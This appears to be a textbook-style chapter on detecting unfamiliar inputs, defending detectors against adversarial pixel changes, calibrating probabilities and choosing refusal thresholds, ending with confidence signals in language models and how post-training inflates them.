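Chen and colleagues measured the effect with changes of at most 8 to each pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) report in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that changes of this size don't visibly alter CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, averaged over six collections of outside images. The row for several garbage classes uses the method of Mohseni and colleagues.

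| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 91.8 | 13.8 | 76.1 | 2.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.8 | 0.3 | 88.1 | 0.9 |
| Several garbage classes | 99.0 | 1.0 | 91.2 | 0.4 |
| One garbage class | 99.3 | 1.2 | 92.6 | 0.8 |

An AUROC of 1.2 percent means that an attacked outside image looked more familiar than an ordinary image in about 99 of 100 pairs. Outside data had made the networks much better at detecting unaltered outside images, but it gave no protection against this attack. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because an attacker who knew about the reversal could push the score the other way.

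Attackers may also want a system to reject familiar images, for example to overwhelm the people who review its refusals. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tested both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 networks. When the attack made outside images look familiar, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability was 57.8 percent with pixel changes of up to 2 and 3.8 percent with changes of up to 8. When it made familiar images look unfamiliar, the AUROC was 68.4 and 27.9 percent for the same two limits.

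Researchers disagree about whether a detector should have to accept altered familiar images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that it should, because the alteration doesn't change what the picture shows. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) argue that a picture with ordinary camera noise is still familiar, but one with a highly unusual pattern of changes arguably isn't. They also point out that making a classifier robust on familiar images usually lowers its accuracy, so they protect only against altered outside images. A system that mustn't refuse valid inputs also needs protection against alterations to familiar images.

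### Training on the worst case

Hein and colleagues proposed an early defence, which trains the network to have low confidence throughout a small neighbourhood of each outlier. During training, a search finds the altered version of the outlier with the highest confidence, and the network learns to lower its confidence on that version. Formally, the method minimises

average of −ln p_y over the known examples + κ · average over the outliers of the largest ln(maximum probability) near each one

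where κ sets the weight of the second part. The original method used noise images as outliers. Chen and colleagues replaced them with photographs from Tiny Images and tested the network on natural outside images, which is a harder and more realistic test.

Their own method, ATOM, applies the same idea to a garbage class. For half of the outliers in each training step, it searches for the altered version with the lowest garbage probability and trains the network to classify that version as garbage. In each pass through the data, it also draws 400,000 candidate outliers, sorts them by garbage probability, and trains on 100,000 of them. The network learns little from the easiest outliers because it already rejects them with near-certainty. The hardest may be pictures of known classes that were included by mistake. For CIFAR-10, ATOM therefore skips the hardest eighth of the candidates and takes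 the next quarter. For CIFAR-100, it skips the hardest half.

The table shows what each part contributes, again as AUROC in percent with pixel changes of up to 8.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence on altered outliers | 97.7 | 78.1 | 89.3 | 59.5 |
| Garbage class, random altered outliers | 99.1 | 68.6 | 89.6 | 58.8 |
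| ATOM | 99.2 | 88.9 | 93.1 | 88.0 |

Training on altered outliers made the largest difference, and selecting them added another 20 to 29 points. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.2 percent for ATOM, 94.4 percent for an ordinary network and 91.5 percent for low-confidence training. ATOM's main drawback was its training time of about 21 hours, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary network and 5 for outlier exposure. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

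The protection is incomplete. When Chen and colleagues searched longer for deceptive pixel changes, and from several starting points, ATOM's AUROC fell to 83.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 82.3 percent on CIFAR-100. Training against tiny pixel changes also did not protect the CIFAR-100 network from larger, more natural ones. The 75 ordinary image corruptions got 93.2 percent of the outside images past a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images.

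A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that several defences had looked strong because their inventors had attacked the classifier instead of the detector, or had allowed only very small changes. When the attacks targeted the detector and could change pixel values by up to 8, almost all of the earlier methods they tested did worse than guessing on CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues also broke two published defences with better-adapted attacks.

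Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed a detector trained on altered images from both the known classes and the outliers, with further outliers produced by a generator network. It clearly outperformed earlier methods under attack. But in a two-dimensional example, training on altered outliers drew the boundary more tightly around the known data, which made known inputs easier to push outside it. Robustness to altered outliers can therefore conflict with robustness to altered known inputs.

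### Proving a limit on confidence

Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced the search for the worst case with a calculation that covers every allowed change. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel could take and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, the ranges give an upper limit on every difference between logits, and therefore on the maximum softmax probability. Training then lowers this limit for the outliers.

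For the chimpanzee, the method proved that no change of up to 1 percent of the pixel range could raise the confidence in any class above 22.7 percent. The next table gives AUROC values for CIFAR-10 networks tested against CIFAR-100 photographs, with the same limit on changes. The guaranteed AUROC is calculated from the proven upper limit on the confidence for each outside image, so no attack within the size limit can bring the AUROC below it.

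| Training | Unaltered | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Low confidence on altered outliers | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
| Proven limits, easiest 80% of outliers | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| Proven limits, all outliers | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

A guaranteed value of zero means only that the calculation could prove nothing useful. The network given low-confidence training withstood the attacks better than either network with proven limits, though a stronger attack might still defeat it. Enforcing the limits on every outlier also made the network worse than ordinary softmax on unaltered images. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to outliers that show CIFAR-10 classes. Confidence on those images can be guaranteed low only by lowering it on the known classes too, so they recommend exempting the hardest fifth of the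 outliers from the limits.

The guarantees are much stronger when the outside images look very different from the known data. A house-number classifier had a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3 percent against CIFAR-100 photographs, even with changes of up to 3 percent of the pixel range. For MNIST digits against handwritten letters, with changes of up to 30 percent of the range, the guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3 percent, although the AUROC on unaltered letters was 99.0 percent.

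The CIFAR-10 network trained on the easiest 80 percent of outliers kept an accuracy of 90.1 percent, the same as an ordinarily trained network of that design. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare this with 71.2 percent for an earlier network trained with interval bounds to classify altered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Proving that outside images get low confidence seems to reduce accuracy much less than proving that familiar images keep the right label. But the calculated ranges become too wide in deep networks, so the method is limited to fairly shallow ones. According to Meinke and colleagues, it doesn't scale to ImageNet.

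Meinke and colleagues avoid that restriction by training a separate detector with proven limits and combining it with any classifier. The detector estimates the familiarity f, and the final output mixes the classifier's probabilities with equal probabilities for all classes, as in the ideal output of outlier exposure. Even if an attack drives the classifier's probability for one class to 1, the highest final probability can't exceed f + (1 − f)/K. With ten classes and a proven limit of 0.2 on f, it is at most 0.28. The classifier can have any depth, and adding the detector hardly affects its accuracy. A constraint on the detector's last layer also prevents the rise towards certainty that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks far from the training data.

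The guarantee covers altered versions of an image from outside the classifier's classes only if the detector can prove a low upper limit on confidence for them, and only up to a chosen size of change. It doesn't cover an unaltered photograph that the detector already classifies as familiar, so it doesn't rule out failures like those on ImageNet-O.

### Defences without a separate outlier collection

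Recent work tries to protect against attacks in both directions without large collections of outliers. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a form of training on altered images. Stoica and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged. Their method makes 25 noisy copies of an input, scores each copy, and takes the median, so a few extreme scores have little influence. It also measures how much the scores vary, because scores for outside images tended to vary more. An input whose median is above the lowest 5 percent of familiar inputs gets a bonus, which is larger when its scores vary less.

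With pixel changes of up to 8, this method raised the AUROC of the softmax score on CIFAR-10 from 3.8 to 52.7 percent against attacks that made outside images look familiar, and from 27.9 to 52.3 percent against attacks that made familiar images look like outside ones. These are large gains, but both results are only slightly better than guessing, which gives 50 percent. With changes of up to 2, the AUROC reached 77.7 percent against both kinds of attack.

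The noise also makes ordinary detection harder. The next table shows this for a score related to entropy. The attacks change pixels by up to 8 to make outside images look familiar. Noise levels are fractions of the pixel range, and the other figures are AUROC in percent.

| Noise level | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 54.3 |
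| 0.25 | 58.8 | 50.5 |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1. Processing the copies together on a graphics card increased the time per image only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

Most of their attacks targeted the underlying score and not the complete method, which calls for caution given how earlier defences failed. One attack did target the complete method, using five noisy copies and pixel changes of up to 4. It was slightly weaker than the standard attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. Stoica and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that attacks without access to the network's weights couldn't reliably degrade the method's score with changes of up to 8.

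## Can one calibrate the probabilities and refuse below a threshold?

A common way to use a classifier safely is to calibrate its probabilities, so that they match how often it is right, and then refuse to answer whenever the largest probability falls below a threshold. Vendrov proposed this for handwritten digits, with a threshold of 90 percent. The method works well on inputs like the training data but becomes unreliable when conditions change. When some inputs belong to no known class, it also needs a separate measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

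### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, we sort a network's predictions into bins by their largest probability. In each bin, we take the gap between the average of those probabilities and the share of predictions that are right. We then average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose one bin holds 600 predictions with an average probability of 95 percent, and 91 percent are right. The other holds 400 with an average of 70 percent, and 60 percent are right. The gaps are 4 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 points.

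The result depends on the choice of bins. If half the predictions in a bin are overconfident and the other half equally underconfident, the gap is zero. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore also report the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the network's probabilities and the ideal output of 1 for the right class and 0 for every other. It needs no bins, but it also improves when the network becomes more accurate, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

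### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides all the logits by one number T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the output less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. One chooses the T that minimises the average of −ln p for the correct class on labelled examples that the network did not train on. Changing T does not change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

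Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the image networks of the time were systematically overconfident and that temperature scaling largely corrected this on familiar data. Some newer networks are underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) that ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, three networks with extensive pretraining, were right more often on ImageNet than their probabilities implied. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2 percent and a calibration error of 9.4 points. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8 percent, but had a calibration error of only 3.8 points. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 2.1 points for the older transformer.

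Better calibration does little to improve the ranking of inputs. Changing the temperature can't alter the ranking when there are two classes, but it can reorder some inputs when there are more. Suppose there are three classes, and the top logit exceeds the other two by 2 each for picture A, and by 1.5 and 10 for picture B. At a temperature of 1, the largest probabilities are 0.79 for A and 0.82 for B, but at 0.5 they are 0.965 and 0.953. Such reversals add no information about the input. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) likewise notes that temperature scaling redistributes probability but can't create a signal where none exists.

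### Chow's rule

Calibrated probabilities tell us where to put the cut-off. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and a refusal costs d, for instance because a person then has to look at the input. If the top class has probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Refusing is cheaper when 1 − p > d, so the best policy is to refuse when

p < 1 − d

Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper by Chow on the trade-off between errors and refusals, is to refuse when the largest probability is below 1 − d, where d is the cost of a refusal divided by the cost of an error. If a misidentified insect costs a laboratory 50 dollars and a specialist's opinion costs 5 dollars, then d is 0.1 and the laboratory should refuse below 90 percent. With two classes, the largest probability is always at least 50 percent, so refusing is never worthwhile if it costs more than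 half as much as an error.

The rule loses money when the network is overconfident. If answers the network gives 92 percent probability are right only 80 percent of the time, the laboratory accepts them at an expected cost of 10 dollars each, when a specialist would have cost 5.

Someone with labelled examples can also skip calibration and choose the cut-off that gives the lowest total loss on those examples. In the first section's example, three right answers had scores of 0.98, 0.94 and 0.70, and two wrong ones had scores of 0.90 and 0.60. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a refusal as a loss of 0.3, Chow's cut-off is 0.70, which refuses only the answer with a score of 0.60 and gives a total loss of 1.3. A cut-off of 0.92 refuses three answers, one of them right, and gives a total loss of 0.9. Five examples are far too few to rely on, but the same method works with thousands.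 Calibration has the advantage that one can move the cut-off when the losses change, without recalculating the totals.

Both approaches assume that future inputs resemble the labelled examples. Chow's rule assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct and that every input belongs to one of the known classes.

### When conditions change

A temperature fitted on clean images can't account for fog or a new camera. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on satellite images with artificial clouds. At a moderate level of cloud, one network had a calibration error of 40.0 points without temperature scaling and 40.3 points with it. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a large study by Ovadia and colleagues (2019) also found that corrections made after training fell short when conditions changed, and that averaging several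 networks worked better.

Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on a random tenth of ImageNet's validation images and applied them to images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For EVA, scaling raised the calibration error by 1.8 points at the fourth level and 3.4 points at the fifth. This seems to happen because EVA starts out underconfident and corruption lowers its accuracy more than its confidence, so the two errors partly cancel without scaling. Suppose a network assigns 80 percent confidence to predictions that are right 90 percent of the time, and scaling raises that confidence to 90 percent. If fog then cuts accuracy to 75 percent, and confidence falls to 77 percent without scaling and 87 percent with it, scaling increases the calibration error from 2 points to 12.

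Relying on this cancellation would be unwise. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, calibration worsened as the corruptions reduced accuracy, just as it does in older networks. They suspect that the resilience on ImageNet came from pretraining on vast numbers of similar pictures.

Roschewitz and colleagues found a correction that does help. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as new mammography scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. When fitting the temperature, they added pictures of textures unrelated to any of the tasks, and about one for every ten ordinary images was enough. For single networks, this gave some of the best calibration under changed conditions, even on medical images that look nothing like textures, but it sometimes made calibration on ordinary images substantially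 worse. For groups of three networks with averaged outputs, adding textures often made calibration worse, and it worked better to scale each network on ordinary data before averaging.

These experiments all test known classes under new conditions, so one of the available labels is still correct. When an input comes from a new class, every label is wrong, and no single temperature can bring the confidence on all such inputs close to zero while keeping it high on familiar ones.

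### When some inputs belong to no class

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on familiar inputs, and 95 percent of the answers it accepts for them are right. If a fifth of all accepted inputs belong to no known class, the accuracy of accepted answers falls to 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percent. Accuracy stays at 90 percent or higher only if such inputs make up at most about 5 percent of those accepted.

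In Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a softmax threshold that accepted 95 percent of ordinary images also accepted 66.5 percent of outside ones. At those rates, outside inputs need to make up only about 26 percent of all inputs to account for a fifth of those accepted.

A separate detector for outside inputs has the false-alarm problem described earlier when such inputs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are outside inputs, a detector that catches 95 percent of them but also flags 20 percent of ordinary inputs raises 2,075 alarms, of which only 95 are real. It still removes most of the danger, because only five of the 7,925 accepted inputs are outside inputs. Whether the detector is worth using depends on how much trouble each alarm causes.

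Suppose each missed outside input adds 1 to the loss, each alarm adds 0.1, and the classifier makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs. The table compares this detector with a stricter threshold that catches 60 percent of the outside inputs and flags 1 percent of ordinary ones.

| Policy | Alarms, 100 outside inputs | Cost | Alarms, 2,000 outside inputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
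| Catch 95%, flag 20% | 2,075 | 212.5 | 3,500 | 450 |
| Catch 60%, flag 1% | 159 | 55.9 | 1,280 | 928 |

The detector that catches 95 percent of outside inputs does worse than no detector when there are 100 such inputs, but it is the best of the three when there are 2,000. The detector and its AUROC are the same in both cases. FPR95 measures performance at one conventional threshold, which may be a poor choice for a particular system.

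Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that users can choose how heavily to weight each kind of mistake, but cannot control the share of out-of-distribution inputs and usually know little about it. It is therefore sensible to compute the weighted error for several plausible shares before fixing a threshold.

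### One rule for errors and outside inputs

Most systems need to refuse both inputs they are likely to misclassify and outside inputs. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible rule for this. Let m be the true probability of the top class, given that the input is familiar, and let r be the input's density among outside inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. The penalties are c_in for refusing a familiar input, c_out for accepting an outside one, and 1 − c_in − c_out for a wrong answer on a familiar one. These weights also have to reflect how common outside inputs are.

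For a given input, accepting has an expected cost proportional to (1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − m) + c_out · r, and refusing has a cost proportional to c_in. The best rule is therefore to refuse when

(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − m) + c_out · r > c_in

If c_out is zero, this is Chow's rule with d = c_in / (1 − c_in). If ordinary errors carry no weight, only the ratio r matters. When both kinds of error carry weight, the rule adds the doubt about the class to the doubt about whether the input is familiar. Suppose the weights are 0.1 for refusing a familiar input, 0.4 for accepting an outside one and 0.5 for an ordinary error. For an input with m = 0.88 and r = 0.12, the sum is 0.5 × (1 − 0.88) + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.06 + 0.048 = 0.108. The system should refuse this input because the sum exceeds 0.1, although neither term does so alone.

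The rule amounts to a softmax threshold that rises as the input becomes less familiar:

| Density ratio r | Lowest acceptable top probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 |
| Above 0.25 | Always refuse |

No fixed threshold on m can do the same. Narasimhan and colleagues give the example of an input for which all known classes are equally likely. With ten known classes, each gets a probability of 10 percent, whether the chance that the input belongs to a new class is 1 percent or 99 percent.

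An ideal garbage-class network gives both r and m. If it was trained on equal numbers of known examples and outliers, r is g/(1 − g), where g is the garbage probability, and m is the largest known-class probability divided by 1 − g. For example, a garbage probability of 0.09 gives an r of about 0.1. In a common case, every wrong answer has the same loss, whether or not the input is familiar, and every refusal has loss d. One can then apply Chow's rule directly to the largest known-class probability, provided that the mix of inputs in use matches the training mix and the outside inputs resemble the training outliers.

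### Combining scores without outliers

Xia and Bouganis had earlier proposed a combination called SIRC, for softmax information retaining combination, which needs no outlier data. It multiplies the softmax doubt by a factor that depends on a second score s, such as the length of the final-layer feature vector:

doubt = (1 − maximum probability) × (1 + exp(−b(s − a)))

The second score, s, should be low for outside inputs. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average s on ordinary data, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. When s is average, the factor is 1.05, so the result depends almost entirely on the softmax score. The factor is 2 when s is three standard deviations below average, and about 8.4 when s is five below. An input with a maximum probability of 0.95 and an s five standard deviations below average then has the same doubt, about 0.42, as an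 input with a maximum probability of 0.60 and an average s.

The next table shows how this worked for a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The second score measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which ordinary features vary most. Each threshold is set to accept 95 percent of the correct answers, and the figures are the percentages of errors and outside images that it also accepts. The last column is an average over nine collections.

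| Score | Errors accepted | Outside images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.1 | 43.3 |
| Energy | 69.8 | 35.3 |
| SIRC | 52.1 | 35.0 |

Energy rejects more outside images but accepts many more errors. SIRC rejects as many outside images without accepting so many errors, but most of its gain comes from easy cases. It cut the share of noise images accepted from 56.8 to 11.0 percent and the share of textures from 36.6 to 19.8 percent. On new classes similar to the known ones, it accepted 60.0 percent of images, compared with 59.7 percent for the softmax score alone.

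Because SIRC multiplies, it accepts an input classified as "cat" with near certainty, however strange the input's features are. If the maximum probability is 0.9999, even a factor of 8.4 leaves the doubt below 0.001. The optimal rule adds the two doubts, so it would refuse the input if r were large enough.

Narasimhan and colleagues compared the approaches with CIFAR-100 as the known data. Their measure is the average penalty on accepted inputs over all refusal rates, so lower is better. An accepted outside image is penalized three times as much as an ordinary error. The methods marked "yes" were also trained on a mixture of random internet pictures and a few ordinary images.

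| Method | Used outliers | House numbers | Textures | Resized LSUN scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 0.318 | 0.350 | 0.392 |
| SIRC, feature length | No | 0.295 | 0.325 | 0.387 |
| Added doubts, feature length | No | 0.223 | 0.241 | 0.294 |
| Added doubts, residual score | No | 0.204 | 0.461 | 0.296 |
| Garbage class | Yes | 0.287 | 0.257 | 0.212 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.312 | 0.259 | 0.204 |
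| Added doubts, learned ratio | Yes | 0.289 | 0.249 | 0.187 |

Adding the doubts from two scores gave the best result in each column, but the best second score differed between columns. The residual score gave the best result on house numbers but a much worse result than plain softmax on textures. A user who doesn't know what inputs will arrive can't use ordinary data to choose the second score.

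Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved a general version of this limit in *SCOD*. They derived the same kind of additive rule, then showed that no learning method trained only on familiar data can come close to it for every possible set of outside inputs. Different sets of outside inputs can require opposite decisions about the same picture, and the familiar data don't show which set will occur.

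Franc and colleagues propose recording unlabelled inputs from the system in use, which include both known and outside inputs, and learning the density ratio by comparing them with the training data. On ImageNet, with outside images from classes chosen to be hard to tell from the known ones, the average risk was 17.5 percent for the softmax score, 14.3 percent for the learned ratio and 6.4 percent for their weighted sum. SIRC with the same ratio reached 14.3 percent. When they replaced the learned ratio with existing detection scores, the sum's average risk was at best about 17.4 percent, and SIRC's was sometimes lower. The large gain therefore depends on a good estimate of the ratio, and they learned theirs from images in the same collections as the test images. Half of the unlabelled images in that experiment were outside images, a far larger share than many systems would record.

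### Choosing thresholds on one set and testing on another

If the outliers used to set a threshold come from the same source as the test images, the result is weak evidence of how the detector will handle new kinds of input. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets. The first supplies the familiar inputs, the second supplies outliers for fitting the detector or its threshold, and the third supplies different outliers for the final test. The procedure rotates through all suitable combinations, 308 for each method.

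A network trained directly to separate the first two datasets was almost perfect on new images from them. Its average accuracy fell to 68 percent on the third dataset, where guessing would give 50 percent. Methods with more adjustable parts tended to lose the most accuracy. The best method overall combined temperature scaling with small changes to the image, but its accuracy was still below 80 percent.

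Shafaei and colleagues assumed that learning a reliable "none" class is not a practical strategy. Their experiment supports this only for narrow outlier data, since each network was given outliers from a single collection. They advise using the widest variety of outliers available, and later work with broad collections got much better results. Their tests also used equal numbers of familiar and outside inputs, so they don't show how many alarms would be false when outside inputs are rare. Ray and Srivastava complained in 2026 that many studies still use the simpler two-dataset test.

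One can set the threshold without tuning on outliers. Xia and Bouganis choose it on labelled familiar data so that the system accepts 95 percent of its correct answers and rejects the other 5 percent. They then test how well this threshold rejects inputs from several outside datasets.

Dhamija and colleagues' figures for digit classifiers are points on the open-set classification rate curve, which plots the share of known inputs accepted and classified correctly against the share of unknown inputs accepted. Each share is calculated within its own group, so the curve doesn't depend on how common unknown inputs are, and users can apply their own estimate of that frequency. The curve also penalises a detector attached to a poor classifier. But it doesn't separate the known inputs that the network refused from those it misclassified. If the curve shows 75 percent of known inputs classified correctly,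 the other 25 percent could be harmless referrals or serious mistakes.

Xia and Bouganis instead plot the average penalty for accepted inputs against the share of correct answers kept. This counts accepted errors directly, but the result changes with the assumed share of outside inputs. The plain softmax score did best when ordinary errors made up most of the penalty, but other methods overtook it as outside inputs became more common. The measure can also mislead when it is used to compare different classifiers, because a network that got only one image right would score perfectly if it was more confident about that image than any other.

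### Better detection and worse refusals in fetal ultrasound

A method that detects unfamiliar images well can still be poor at choosing which answers to refuse. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection in Fetal Ultrasound*, studied a network that decides whether a scan shows the abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. They also trained networks on the same scans to recognise the scanner model, the type of image, or the mother's weight group, and used each network's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar scans. They trained 160 networks in total, covering four tasks and eight ways of measuring uncertainty, with five training runs for each combination.

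The scanner networks were the best at detecting scans from another hospital and from African clinics with less advanced equipment, with almost every measure of uncertainty. Wong and colleagues then used each network's uncertainty to decide which of the anatomy network's answers to refuse. The scanner networks' uncertainty generally worked less well for this than the anatomy networks' own. A network trained to recognise scanners may be uncertain about a scan from a new machine even when the anatomy network reads it correctly, and refusing that answer only adds to the clinicians' work.

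The refusal test used only scans of the four known body parts, so it measured how well each score found errors on known classes. The anatomy networks were by far the best at detecting scans of other body parts from the original source. Wong and colleagues recommend using the best detector to monitor incoming data for changes and decide when the network needs retraining. For referring uncertain cases to a clinician, they recommend the score that leaves the fewest errors among the accepted answers.

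## Do the same signals work in language models?

A language model is a softmax classifier with one class for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. At each step, the model gives every token a probability, picks one and adds it to the text. The probability of the chosen token can serve as a confidence score, as in an image classifier. The counterpart of a garbage class is a token or an answer option that means "I don't know" or "none of these". Both signals carry useful information in language models. But the training that turns a model into a chat assistant often inflates the probabilities, and several companies no longer show them to customers.

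### The probability of an answer letter

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case, because a single token such as "B" is the whole answer. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, told 14 chat models to reply with only a letter and used that letter's probability as the confidence score. Across five question sets, the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones ranged from 51.8 percent for Falcon 7B, which got 29 percent right, to 85.5 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, which got 87 percent right. More accurate models generally had a higher AUROC (correlation 0.83). Mixtral was an exception, with an accuracy of 69 percent but an AUROC of only 62 percent.

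Most of the models were overconfident, and calibration error had no significant correlation with accuracy. More accurate models were better at ranking their answers by how likely they were to be correct, but when they gave answers a probability of 95 percent, the share that were correct was not reliably closer to 95 percent.

The ranking was enough to set a useful threshold. Plaut and colleagues used 20 labelled questions to choose each model's threshold, scoring a right answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −2. Per 100 questions, the threshold raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. All these models are now old, and they answered without reasoning first, whereas most current models reason before answering hard questions.

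### One answer in many wordings

In free text, the probability of an answer is spread over all the ways of phrasing it. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and produces these replies:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.4 |
| It's Paris | 0.3 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.2 |
| Rome | 0.1 |

The largest probability is only 0.4 and the entropy is 1.28 nats, although the model answers "Paris" nine times in ten. If we add up the probabilities of replies that mean the same thing, we get 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

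The probability of a sentence also depends on its length, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a sentence probability of 0.36, so a long answer can have a low probability even if every token in it had a high one. Averaging over the tokens removes most of the effect of length, but the result still mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing.

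*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) proposed sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of model and task, with models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. With ten samples per question, the average AUROC for finding wrong answers was 79.0 percent, compared with 69.1 percent for entropy over exact wordings.

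A version that only counts the samples in each group did about as well. It doesn't need token probabilities, so it works on any model that can answer the same question repeatedly.

Entropy over meanings detects answers that vary from one sample to the next. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. But if a model has learned a common misconception, it will repeat the same wrong answer every time and the entropy will be zero. Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. In one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

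### What post-training does to the probabilities

Developers pretrain a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and post-trained models on MMLU, a collection of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points, computed from the probabilities of all four answer letters. The chat format is the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

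| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |

Across six models, post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 points and calibration error by about 16 points. When the models were asked whether an answer was true, the probability they gave to "true" was on average 16 points higher if the answer appeared as their own than if it appeared in the user's message.

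*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models tend to be calibrated. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, so if a model gave 70 percent probability to answers that were right only 60 percent of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the loss. Long training should make such an easy improvement. Training for reward doesn't have this effect. Suppose answer A is right 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. But if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, choosing in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.52, while always choosing A gets 0.6.

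Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, so *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes post-training as redistributing that model's probability. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(average reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1, answer A's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.92. On a question where it started at 0.8, it rises to 0.9994. Both are now too high, but the more reliable answer still scores higher. This fits what Plaut and colleagues found, although real post-training often rewards what people like rather than what is correct.

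Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation on three versions of one Mistral model, measuring each version's confidence in the meaning of its answers. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. The version further trained on preferences between pairs of answers was much worse calibrated.

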